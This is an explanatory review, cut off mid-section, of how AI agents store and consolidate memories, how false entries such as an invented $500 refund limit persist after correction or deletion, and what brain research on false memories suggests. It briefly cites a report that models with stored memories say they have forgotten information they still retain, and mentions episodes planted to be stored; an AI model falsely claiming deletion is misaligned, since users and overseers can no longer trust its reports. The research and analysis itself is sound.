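# Memory consolidation and lasting errors in AI agents

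## Layered agent memory and how an error becomes lasting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It reads messages, calls other software such as a search engine or a payment system, and uses the results to choose the next step. Many agents now work for the same person or company for months. For example, a coding assistant learns a project's conventions, and a support agent follows a case through a dozen conversations. Rereading six months of chat before every answer would be slow and expensive, so these agents keep written memories and repeatedly rewrite them. Some of those memories will be wrong, and by the time somebody notices, the agent may have based other memories on them.

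### Why agents store memories, and where

The language model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, describe it as natively stateless. Each run starts from the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and from whatever text the program gives it, called the context window. For an agent to use on Tuesday what a user said on Monday, some program has to save it and put it back into the window. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, give the example of a vegetarian who mentions the diet once and whose assistant suggests chicken in the next session.

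A long context window is enough for a short history, and windows now run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). But longer windows take more computation, models tend to neglect the middle of a long text, and a working relationship of several months will eventually outgrow any window. More importantly for this section, *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long window provides capacity, whereas memory involves deciding what to keep, in what form, which of two conflicting entries to believe, and what to delete. Each of these decisions can introduce an error or remove one.

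In an invented example, a shop's refund limit is $200. A staff member writes to the shop's support agent, "I think the refund limit went up to $500." The agent stores "the refund limit is $500" and later derives the rule "approve refunds under $500" from that entry.

The message arrives in the context window and disappears when the session ends unless something saves it. Many systems save it in a store of episodes. An episode is a record of one event, conversation or task attempt, kept close to its original form. Here, the episode is the chat transcript. A corrupted episode has false, outdated or planted content, whatever the cause, so this transcript counts as corrupted even though the colleague wrote in good faith.

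Consolidated memory is the layer above the episodes. It holds the summaries, facts, lessons and rules that a model produces by rewriting episodes into something shorter and more general, a process called consolidation. "The refund limit is $500" is a consolidated memory, and so is the rule. The rule is also a derived memory, meaning an entry produced from other stored entries. LangChain's *Memory overview*, a guide from a company that makes tools for building agents, describes two ways developers can arrange this layer. One is a single profile, which the model rewrites each time something changes, and the other is a collection of small separate entries. The profile becomes error-prone as it grows. The collection loses less information, but updating it requires finding the entry that needs changing.

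*Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a fairly typical store, which holds conversation logs and short facts. Once 50 new facts have piled up, the system groups similar ones and merges those dated within seven days of each other. It uses the logs only to extract facts, and the agent never searches them when it answers. So in a design like this, the words "I think" would still be in the logs but would not affect any refund.

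The last layer is the model's weights. LangChain's guide notes that agents seldom change their own weights, so in most systems this layer stays fixed while the others change. An error that does reach the weights is harder to remove because it isn't stored in any single record.

### What each step can do to a false entry

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the life of a memory as three operators. In slightly simplified notation, with M for the memory store:

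- Formation: M′ = F(M, φ), where φ is new material such as a message or a tool's output.
- Evolution: M″ = E(M′), which merges entries, settles conflicts and discards what seems useless.
- Retrieval: m = R(M, o, Q), where o is what the agent currently observes and Q is the task.

The model then chooses its action from o, m and Q. A stored falsehood reaches the agent's decisions through m, so neither a false entry nor a correction affects that day's decisions unless retrieval selects it. F also takes the old store M as an input, so existing memories help to shape new ones, and a falsehood can carry over into new memories without any decision about a refund.

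In everyday terms, the steps of the cycle are write, consolidate, retrieve and update. (Evolution covers both consolidating and updating.) The refund example first goes wrong at the writing step, where the agent stored a colleague's doubt as a fact. In many systems the model extracts facts as it writes, so a first round of consolidation happens before anything reaches the store. If a doubt is dropped then, no later step can recover it unless the transcript is also kept. Checks at this point are rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works on agents with persistent state by the steps each one touches. Of these, 200 dealt with writing and 87 with checking an entry before the agent may rely on it. The counts suggest where to look for failures, though they measure what researchers work on rather than how often failures happen.

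Consolidation can then strengthen the entry by adding related entries that support it. The prompt for one such step, printed in *DyadMem* (2026), gives the model only memories already captured from the session, not the dialogue itself, and forbids it to invent evidence. That ban is sensible, but it doesn't stop the $500 error, because the false statement is already among the permitted evidence. Rules for settling conflicts can also cause harm. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces the prompt of a system called LightMem, which keeps the more recent of two directly conflicting entries and deletes the older one. If the store held "the refund limit is $200" from the staff manual, the colleague's later remark would replace it. The same rule would remove the false limit once somebody stored a correction, but it might not remove "approve refunds under $500", which is an instruction and not obviously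 the same fact.

The system retrieves entries mostly by resemblance. It turns the request and the entries into lists of numbers and picks the entries closest to the request, whether or not they are true. A request for a $450 refund may well be closer to the rule than to the page of the manual that contradicts it. Ding and colleagues warn more generally that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the query more strongly. Retrieved entries also influence new ones. According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), mem0 and similar systems look up related memories and show them to the model alongside the new messages, and the model writes new memories from both.

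In Ding and colleagues' reading of the literature, when an update fails to fix an error, it is usually because the update changes only one entry at a time. The system replaces the wrong fact but leaves the summaries, skills and commitments it had drawn from that fact. The store then holds the corrected fact, "the refund limit is $200", alongside the old rule, "approve refunds under $500".

How much a correction leaves behind depends on the system. Four of them come up often:

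- mem0 stores short facts that a language model extracts from conversations, and its current version only adds entries, with nothing overwritten or deleted during extraction, according to Mem0's *Platform* guide.
- LangMem, described in LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, has a model insert and revise entries, plain strings by default, and delete them where the settings allow.
- Graphiti, as Zep's *Graphiti* page explains, keeps the raw episodes and stores facts as links in a graph, each with the dates between which it held and a trail back to its episode.
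- A-MEM, from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, stores linked notes that hold the original content plus generated keywords, tags and a description, and a new note can cause the model to rewrite those additions on older notes.

mem0 used to work differently. In the 2025 design that Chhikara and colleagues described, the model compared each new fact with the ten most similar old ones and chose to add, update, delete or do nothing. The company dropped this in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives the reason: overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deletion sometimes removed things that mattered later. The same release began to store the agent's own statements with equal weight to the user's. On a test of whether the system could recall what the assistant had said, the score rose from 46.4 to 98.2. That is a real gain. It also means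 that if the agent tells a customer "your refund is within our $500 limit", that sentence can become a memory in its own right.

Keeping both the old and the new fact works for things that change. In Mem0's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and each entry is true for its own period. But the $500 limit was never true. If its entry closes on the day of the correction, the memory still implies that the limit was $500 until then, and an agent reviewing last month's refunds would check them against the wrong limit. Mem0's own figures suggest that this design has difficulty with plain contradictions. On BEAM, a benchmark of very long histories, it scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions at one million tokens, the lowest of ten categories, compared with 64.1 overall.

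### Three tests for a lasting error

A lasting error is a false memory that still affects an agent's behaviour after an event that should have ended its influence. There are three such events, and an error counts as lasting if it persists after any one of them.

**The agent still uses the error after a correction is stored.** Suppose the support agent is told that the limit is $200 and saves this, and a customer then asks for $450. The agent may answer "$200" when asked about the limit but still approve the $450, because the request retrieves the old rule instead of the corrected limit. A test that only asks about the limit would miss this error. *MemOps* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, replaces an earlier value with a corrected one and checks whether systems still rely on the old value. An old entry can remain in the store without affecting the agent's decisions. *Graph-Based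 Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Kumiho, that keeps every past revision for auditing but excludes outdated ones from ordinary retrieval.

**It survives deletion of its source.** The fact or rule remains after the owner deletes the transcript it came from. This test has the most direct evidence. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret code, had the system build a summary containing it, deleted the original message and then asked for the code in a single question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced the code in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that went through the same steps but never received the code never produced it. In a further experiment, only the code's three parts remained, in separate entries, along with a public rule for joining them. Three open models still reassembled the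 full code in 62 to 99% of cases.

The two-thirds figure should not be applied to commercial products, because the summary joined the stored texts word for word and the model saw the whole memory at once. The figure may also be too low for the set-up that was tested, since the scoring could count a correct reply in the wrong format as a failure. The codes were genuine secrets rather than mistakes, but the route by which they survived does not depend on whether the information is true. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports a related failure, in which language models with stored memories fail to delete information when users ask them to, even when they reply that they have forgotten it. Removing only the messages that match the request is not enough, because other messages depend on them.

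**The error returns after later consolidation.** Suppose the owner deletes both the transcript and the stored fact. For a week, every answer about the limit is right. Then a background job goes through the store, finds the surviving rule or one of the agent's old replies to a customer, and writes "the refund limit is $500" again. This is the worst of the three in practice, because anyone who checked during that week would have concluded that the repair had worked. Such a route existed in a run that *Forget the Lineage* reports on LoCoMo, a standard set of long conversations. The model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue, and a summary could carry over a detail from an older summary. That count measures the size of the network through which an error could return, but not how often errors do.

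Two other failures look like a lasting error from outside. The first is forgetting, in which the agent has no stored limit or fails to retrieve it, and the remedy is to supply the fact. With a lasting error, a wrong entry is stored, so supplying the right fact may not be enough. The second is an error the agent makes afresh each time, which needs no memory. For example, a refund page might have a confusing layout that leads the model to misread $200 as $500 whenever it looks. Cleaning the store won't fix this. The error can also look like a lasting one on the third test, because an agent that misreads the page every morning and saves the result will seem to restore whatever its owner deletes. Running the same task with an agent that never received the original false message can distinguish the two, which was the purpose of the matched agents in Saleh and colleagues' experiment. If the clean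 agent makes the mistake too, the cause is something other than the old memory.

### Where the comparison with brains stops

The terms "episode" and "consolidation" come from the study of human memory, where consolidation means the slow process that makes memories lasting. Brains and agents both turn single experiences into general knowledge, and both can do this with a misleading experience. Findings about brains are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about agents, but they are not evidence about agents.

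Agent memory differs greatly from human memory, mostly in the agent's favour. An agent can keep an exact copy of a transcript and reread it without altering it, while in the brain, as Liang and colleagues note, retrieval opens a period in which the memory can change. An agent can also keep every earlier version of an entry, along with its provenance, the record of where the entry came from and which entries it was derived from. Someone who doubts the refund rule can then follow links back to the fact and from there to the words "I think". A person with a false belief has no unaltered original to check, no log of earlier versions and no list of the conclusions that depend on the belief.

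Han and colleagues similarly argue that compressing and deleting an agent's memories are policy choices rather than counterparts of sleep. They also warn that talk of prediction error, the gap between what a memory leads one to expect and what is observed, can hide the need for plain verification, audit logs and a way to undo changes. Although agents can keep exact records, only 27 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey offered any way to roll back a bad memory or its effects. If a support agent deletes its transcripts after extracting the facts, its owner can't check a memory such as "the refund limit is $500" against what was actually said.

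## Consolidation and implanted false memories in the brain

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing large parts of his hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reports that Molaison could no longer form memories of events and had also lost memories of events from the years leading up to the surgery. His intelligence and his oldest memories seemed unharmed, so those memories presumably depended on another part of the brain. The leading candidate was the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and general knowledge.

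Neuroscientists call this shift systems consolidation. Over days to years, a memory is reorganised and comes to depend more on the neocortex. The brain research matters to designers of agents mainly for what happens to memories that were false to begin with, since reorganisation might remove the falsehood, preserve it, or preserve it while losing its source.

### The standard account

Molaison was one patient with extensive damage, so much of the evidence for systems consolidation comes from animals. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, reviewed experiments in which researchers damaged the hippocampus at different times after learning. In two rat studies, animals with damage within 24 hours of learning performed at chance, while those with later damage did much better.

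The animals without a hippocampus did worst soon after learning, so something in the rest of the brain must have grown stronger afterward. This result rules out the simpler explanation that the brain makes two copies of every memory at the start, a hippocampal copy that fades fast and a cortical copy that fades slowly. If that were true, animals left with only the cortical copy should have done best soon after learning, when that copy was freshest.

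In *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) describe and then criticize the standard explanation of systems consolidation. In this explanation, an event activates cells across the neocortex, some responding to the room, others to a face or a voice. The hippocampus binds these cells together, and a small group of its own cells serves as an index. The neurons whose changes hold the memory are together called its engram. Later, a cue such as the same room activates the index, which reactivates the cortical cells, and the person remembers. Over time the cortical cells strengthen their links with each other. Eventually any of them can reactivate the whole pattern, and the hippocampus is no longer involved.

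### Why the brain has a fast learner and a slow one

The standard account describes a handover but doesn't explain why the brain would need one. McClelland and colleagues argued that the neocortex can't learn everything at once without wrecking the knowledge it already stores. Their explanation, complementary learning systems theory, has since shaped research on brains and artificial neural networks.

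The theory gives the neocortex the job of finding structure across many experiences, such as what birds have in common. A system that does this should learn slowly, because each experience is only one sample of the world and may be a misleading one. A running average shows the logic in miniature. Let m be the current estimate of some quantity, x the value in a new experience, and ε the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each experience:

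m ← m + ε(x − m)

With a learning rate of ε = 0.05, one false experience moves the estimate 5% of the way towards the false value. Twenty repetitions in a row move it 64% of the way, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. But if only one experience in twenty is false, the estimate hovers around 5% of the way. Protection therefore depends on mixing in true experiences as well as on a low learning rate, because an error repeated without them will eventually pull the estimate to the false value, however slowly the system learns.

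McClelland and colleagues showed the same thing in a small neural network. They trained it on facts about eight living things, including robins, canaries, salmon and oaks, until it had sorted them into trees, flowers, birds and fish. This sorting let the network correctly give a sparrow the properties that robins and canaries share after learning only that a sparrow is a bird. Then they taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. In one version, they trained it only on penguin facts, which it learned quickly, but it began to give penguin answers for the other animals too, and to a lesser extent for plants. In the other version, they mixed the penguin facts with the earlier ones, and learning took much longer but disrupted the network's existing knowledge far less.

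An earlier simulation by McCloskey and Cohen had an even worse outcome. Their network learned one list of word pairs, then a second list that gave the same cue words new partners. It lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single item on the second right, whereas people still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second. The network's failure is called catastrophic interference. Overlap between stored patterns lets a network generalise from robins to sparrows, but it also lets one odd fact spread. One remedy is to store each item in a pattern that barely overlaps with the others, but the network then loses its ability to generalise.

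The brain therefore uses two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores each experience in its own sparse pattern, then gradually feeds it to the neocortex, mixed in with other experiences. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal needs to avoid that watering hole after meeting one lion there, but it shouldn't revise everything it knows about other animals because of that encounter.

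The feeding seems to happen through replay, in which hippocampal cells fire again in the order they fired during the experience, but about twenty times faster. Replay occurs during rest and sleep, in short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. Disrupting these ripples in rats impaired consolidation, so replay probably contributes to it. Replay is biased towards rewarding places, and experimenters can also steer it. *Enhance, delete, incept* (Spiers and Bendor, 2014) describes rats that learned to associate sounds with locations. Playing a sound while they slept biased replay towards its location. In people, repeating a smell or sound from training during deep sleep improves later memory, typically by around 10%.

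Kumaran and colleagues think selective replay lets an animal give extra weight to events that are rare but important. Their example is a child who has learned that dogs are friendly and then meets a vicious one. The extra weight makes sense when the attack is real. But surprise and emotion can mark an event as important without showing that it is true, and nothing in the replay evidence suggests that the hippocampus checks whether what it replays is true. A frightening falsehood would presumably get the same extra weight.

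The theory has needed revision since 1995. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the neocortex can learn new information quickly when it fits existing knowledge. This is a problem for the idea that slow learning keeps errors out, because a plausible falsehood also fits existing knowledge. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points to many findings that people learn structure within minutes, apparently with help from the hippocampus, which the original theory had reserved for single experiences. The two systems' roles therefore overlap more than the textbook version suggests. The computational argument for mixing old and new information still holds, because it applies to any network with overlapping representations, wherever it is in the brain.

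### Whether a memory ever leaves the hippocampus

The standard account treats all memories of facts and events alike. On this account, the neocortex can eventually store the memory of your tenth birthday party in as much detail as the hippocampus once did. Nadel and Moscovitch challenged this with multiple trace theory, which proposes that a detailed memory of a particular event always needs the hippocampus, however old the memory is. In their theory, only general knowledge, meaning the regularities shared by many events, becomes independent of the hippocampus.

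Trace transformation theory, which Moscovitch later developed with Winocur, Sekeres and others, adds that several versions of a memory can exist side by side. For the birthday party, these are a detailed version that includes what the guests wore and how the cake looked, the gist that Sam brought out the cake, and a schema of what usually happens at birthday parties. Different brain regions support each version, and the one a person uses depends on the task and on what has faded. On this view, the balance among the versions changes as a memory ages, but the memory does not move from one region to another.

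On the standard account, someone whose hippocampus fails should keep old memories of birthday parties in full. Moscovitch and his colleagues expect that person to know what birthday parties are but to have lost the particulars of every one. Moscovitch and Gilboa cite many studies that found the second pattern, along with brain imaging in which the hippocampus is active during detailed recall of events of any age. They concede that a minority of studies found cortical memories just as rich, but suspect that those studies measured richness poorly.

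Moscovitch and Gilboa's 2022 paper lists eleven premises behind the standard account. All memory theories share two of them, that the hippocampus binds an event together and that it acts as an index. They argue that the other nine fail, including the premises that the hippocampus has a time-limited role, that all memories follow the same course, and that the process cannot reverse. Against the last of these, they cite rats whose old, generalised memory became specific and dependent on the hippocampus again after the animals returned to the training place. They would replace the term "systems consolidation" with "memory systems reorganization".

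Moscovitch is not a neutral judge, because he helped to invent both of the rival theories. But Park and Kaang (2026), in *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, also find a continuing role for the hippocampus. In some rat experiments, hippocampal damage more than seven days after training left fear of the training place intact, as the standard account predicts. In another experiment, silencing one part of the hippocampus impaired a memory more than six months old. The older view that memories eventually stop depending on the hippocampus looks wrong for detailed memories. Both camps agree that a general version of a memory can eventually guide behaviour without the detailed one, which is what matters most for the fate of a false memory.

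### Lost detail and silent engrams

Fear memories in mice can lose detail within two weeks. In *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation* (2025), Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues gave mice a foot shock in one box and later placed them either in that box or in a different one. Frightened mice freeze, so the time they spend motionless is a measure of fear. After two days, the mice froze much more in the box where they had received the shock, but after fourteen days they froze in both.

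The usual interpretation is that the memory was no longer tied to a particular place. Freezing can't quite prove this, since a mouse might still tell the boxes apart and simply have become warier. Generalising can also be useful, because a danger in one place may well turn up in a similar one. Still, by the second week, a memory of danger in one box was controlling behaviour in another box where nothing had ever happened.

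The neocortex starts its own record before the hippocampus has finished. According to Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues (2024), in *Memory persistence*, some cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, join the engram during learning. These cells are silent at first, which means that experimenters can trigger the memory by activating them with light, but natural reminders, such as the place where the animal learned, don't activate them. Over the following weeks, with input from the hippocampus, the cells mature until natural reminders work, and the hippocampal cells go silent.

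If this is right, the long-term record begins to form before the animal can find out whether the memory is accurate. Early behaviour also poorly predicts what the neocortex will later express. Testing only natural recall in the first few days would miss the cortical part of the engram.

### The false memory that Ramirez and colleagues implanted

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box in which they had never received a shock. They used mice whose recently active brain cells could be made to produce a light-sensitive protein. Doxycycline, a drug given in the food, blocked production, so the researchers could choose when to label active cells. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only about 2 to 6% of cells respond to any one place.

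1. With the drug out of their food, the mice explored a harmless box, A. The cells that responded to box A produced the light-sensitive protein. The researchers then put the drug back, which prevented any further labelling.
2. The next day the mice went into a different box, B, and received foot shocks. During the shocks, blue light from an implanted optical fibre switched the box A cells on.
3. Over the following two days the researchers measured freezing in box A and in an unfamiliar box, C.

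The mice froze much more in box A than they had earlier, but not in box C. This first experiment compared eight mice that had the light-sensitive protein with six controls whose labelled cells produced only a red marker. The controls went through the same training, including the light, and showed no such fear of A. In a second experiment, the mice also visited box C before the shocks. It used eleven experimental mice, twelve with only the marker, and nine that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. Again, only the experimental group became afraid of A. The groups were small, but the differences were large enough to be statistically significant.

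In the most convincing check, the researchers labelled the cells for box C instead of box A, and the mice froze in C but not in A. General nervousness or a side effect of the light can't explain this result, because the fear depended on which box's cells the researchers had reactivated.

In a fourth box, D, the experimental mice froze about 25% of the time while the light was on, and only at background levels while it was off. Recalling the false memory activated the amygdala, a region central to fear, about as much as recalling the real one did. A separate group of mice avoided one half of a two-chamber box after the researchers had paired the cells active in that half with the shock. The implanted memory also seemed to compete with the true one, since the experimental mice were less afraid than controls of box B, where the shocks had really happened.

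The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. There, the groups of cells activated by boxes A and C overlapped by about 30%, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suspected that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity, which a crude pulse of light would not reproduce.

The experimenters implanted a link between box A and a shock, both of which the mice had experienced separately. Spiers and Bendor point out that the technique can only join things an animal has already experienced. It is therefore a good model of one kind of error, in which true components are combined into a false memory. It cannot write arbitrary content into a brain, and Ramirez and colleagues themselves said in 2014 that its relation to human false memory remained unclear.

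The experiment also provides little evidence about how durable the false memory was, because testing ended within days of the shock and nobody tried to correct the memory. Golbabaei and colleagues later filled part of this gap by implanting the same kind of memory and testing it after two or fourteen days. At two days, the mice were mainly afraid of the box whose cells the researchers had reactivated. At fourteen days, they still feared that box but also froze in another one, which suggests that the false memory had become less specific over time, as true memories do.

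The blurring depended on new neurons. When the researchers used radiation to cut the birth of hippocampal neurons by about 80%, the implanted fear was still specific to its box at fourteen days. When they labelled cells in the prefrontal cortex instead of the hippocampus, the fear was imprecise from the start. This last result is somewhat hard to reconcile with silent engrams, because those mice responded to the boxes themselves after only two days, with no light. Perhaps activating the cells during the shock made them responsive early. Golbabaei and colleagues also caution that stimulating one region probably engaged others. They stopped at fourteen days because their labelling fades soon after, so their experiment doesn't show whether an implanted fear outlives a mouse's later experience of safety.

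Mice can link two unrelated events simply because they happen close together in time, even without light stimulation of their brains. Buhusi, Oprisan and Buhusi (2023), in *The future of integrative neuroscience*, summarise an experiment by Lau and colleagues in which mice learned that one signal predicted a shock. The mice were then exposed to a second, neutral signal while the cells involved in the first memory were still highly excitable. The next day they froze in response to the neutral signal. Separating the two signals by 24 hours prevented this error, as did silencing the cells of the first memory.

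### How people come to remember things that didn't happen

Experiments on people can't label cells, but they can test whether false memories can be corrected, and participants can say where they think a memory came from. Errors in these studies often come from suggestibility or misattribution. In suggestibility, a person absorbs false information from outside, such as from a leading question. In misattribution, a person recalls something but assigns it to the wrong source. The two often occur together, as when someone hears a detail from an interviewer and later remembers having seen it.

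Elizabeth Loftus produced much of the evidence on how suggestion affects memory. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked one third how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another third the same question with "hit", and did not ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. In the "smashed" group, 32% said yes, compared with 14% in the "hit" group and 12% in the group not asked about speed.

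Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, planted a more specific detail. Students watched slides in which a car stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then answered a question that mentioned one of the signs. When later asked to pick the slide they had seen, 75% chose correctly if the question had named the right sign and 41% if it had named the wrong one. In a further experiment with a delayed test, the misleading question reduced accuracy more when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides, presumably because the students by then remembered less of the original detail that could contradict it.

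Loftus took such results as a sign that new information can alter the old memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) disagreed. They asked participants to choose between the original item and a new one, leaving out the suggested item. Misled participants did about as well as those who had not been misled, so the original memory had apparently survived, and the suggestion had been the more readily available answer. If a suggestion overwrites the original, a correction has to come from outside, but if the two coexist, a better question may be enough to recover the original.

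Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, tried to implant a memory of an entire childhood event. They gave each of 24 participants a booklet with four stories about their childhood. Three were true and came from a relative, and the fourth was a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, crying, and being rescued by an elderly stranger. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then had two interviews. They recalled about 68% of the true events. Seven of the 24 (29%) remembered the mall story fully or in part at first, and six (25%) still did in the interviews.

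The original study had only 24 participants, a small sample for a finding that lawyers went on to cite in court. In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 123 participants and published their analysis plan in advance. They judged that 35% had a false memory of being lost. The effect is evidently real, but the rate depends on whether partial recollections count as memories or only vivid ones do. Many children also do get lost, and some participants may have moved a real memory of being lost to the suggested mall. That would still be an error, similar to the one in the mice, because real elements would be combined incorrectly.

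*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to undo implanted memories. The researchers asked 52 participants about four childhood events that their parents had supposedly reported, two of them true and two invented but plausible. Over three interviews, the rate of false memories rose to 27% under minimal suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion. The researchers then tried to reverse the false memories in two ways. One was to explain that a memory can come from family stories or photographs rather than from the event. The other was to explain that repeated interviews can create false memories.

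The rates fell back to roughly 15% and 25%, about where they had been after the first interview. Memories of the true events changed much less. That comparison is the study's strength, because an intervention that made people doubt everything would also have reduced false memories, but with unacceptable damage to true ones. A year later, only 5% of the false events were still classified as memories, but by then the researchers had told participants which events were invented, so this result is little evidence of how well source reminders work.

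The study gave the source reminder alongside a general warning about false memories, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reminder. A person who stops endorsing a memory may also still have it. That may hardly matter to a court, but it would matter if the old version returned once the warning's effect had faded. The study could not test this because participants learned the truth before the follow-up. Separate experiments have examined whether recall itself opens a memory to change.

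### Predictions for agents

An agent's memory store has no replay and no silent cells, but the brain research does suggest some specific comparisons.

Slow consolidation should keep out isolated errors. Suppose two agents receive the same hundred episodes, one of which is corrupted. An agent that waits until several independent episodes agree before rewriting its rules should act on the falsehood less often than one that rewrites them after every episode. It matters that the episodes are independent, because repetition let an error into the running average, and an agent that saves its own replies can produce that repetition itself. If the support agent from the earlier example tells four customers that refunds go up to $500, it has five records of the limit but only one source, the colleague who wasn't sure.

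By the same arithmetic, a learner that changes very little after one false episode also changes very little after one true correction. Once "approve refunds under $500" has become a rule, an agent that consolidates slowly should be slower to abandon it. An experiment that counted only the errors the agent avoided learning would make slow consolidation look better than it is.

Selecting what to consolidate should help only if the selection favours reliable information. Replay in the brain favours what is rewarding or surprising, and an agent that copied this would prioritise a colleague's surprising news about refunds over a routine page of the manual. A fair test would compare selection by surprise with selection by agreement among sources, with the same number of entries consolidated in each case. If both methods admitted equally many errors, the result would count against the idea that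 selection protects against them.

Losing a memory's source should lead to two measurable kinds of error. Mice with an old fear memory froze in the wrong box, and the students in Loftus's experiment were easier to mislead once their memory of the slides had faded. So an agent that stores "the refund limit is $500" without the speaker, the date or the words "I think" should more often apply the limit to the wrong cases, such as another shop's refunds, and more often keep using it when the manual gives a different limit. Testing this requires entries of equal length that differ only in whether they keep those details, because a longer entry might do better simply by containing more text.

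Restoring the source should then reduce reliance on false memories and mostly preserve reliance on true ones, as it did for Oeberst and colleagues' participants. The researchers' two doubts suggest the controls. One group of agents would see where each memory came from, and another would see only a general warning that memories can be wrong. If the warning worked equally well, showing the source would have no added benefit. The agents should also face the same decisions again after the source information has left the context window, because an agent that refuses a $450 refund while it can see the colleague's "I think" may approve the next one when it can't.

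## How wrong episodes enter memory and get reused

Slow consolidation dilutes a false episode only if most of the other episodes are true. Designers therefore first have to choose which episodes an agent may store, and which of those it may retrieve and imitate.

Corrupted episodes have three main origins. Some are the agent's own mistakes, such as a refund it miscalculated and then saved as an example of how to do refunds. The $500 limit is another such mistake, because the agent turned a colleague's guess into a fact. Other episodes were correct when the agent stored them but are now out of date. The rest are planted by someone who wrote them hoping the agent would store them. A check that works well against one type can be useless against another.

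### Agents copy the episodes they retrieve

Many agents use past tasks as worked examples. For each new task, the program retrieves the most similar old ones and the agent's answers to them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each agent did between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, and most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

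The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone proves little, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. In a more convincing comparison, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own old answers with correct ones. The agent immediately performed better with the correct answers, so the flaws in its stored answers were hurting its performance. When the agent stored every attempt, this gap widened over the run because the agent copied a flawed path, stored the result and later copied that.

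The researchers then compared four rules for what to store. Each agent began with 100 to 180 examples. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right, as reported in the paper's first version.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
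| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference to the third. Storing only correct attempts was best for all three, but the researchers identified those with an answer key, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. Few working agents have an answer key, so the language-model judge is the realistic option. Using it nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent would have done better with only its original 180 examples.

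Deletion gave similar results. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. When the answer key decided which records were added, this rule cut the health-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy. This saves space, but rarely used records are not necessarily wrong. Another rule deleted a record after the agent had used it several times if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With the answer key, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network traffic. With the language-model judge, accuracy on network traffic fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge admits wrong records and also causes good ones to be deleted.

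In the July 2026 version of their paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues conclude that later task results can serve as quality labels for memories, with no extra labeling needed. This holds only where something reliable already scores the tasks. The researchers also warn that even a seemingly correct record can be a misleading example. A $450 refund on a coat and a $450 refund on a gift card look alike to a retrieval system, but the shop may have different rules for them, so checking that one was handled correctly doesn't establish that the agent should handle the other the same way.

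### False explanations of failure

An agent can also store its own account of why something went wrong. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model writes a note about the cause of a failed attempt, and the program puts the note into the context window for the next attempt.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, went through old logs of Reflexion running on gpt-3.5-turbo in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt, so the agent always had the truth in front of it. To find notes that had stopped changing, the researchers defined a reflection repetition rate. For n notes on one task:

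RRR = (number of notes that are near copies of an earlier note) / (n − 1)

A near copy is a note whose text is at least 0.85 similar to an earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes five notes and three of the last four are near copies, the near-copy rate is 0.75. The researchers call a task's memory frozen when this rate is 0.5 or higher.

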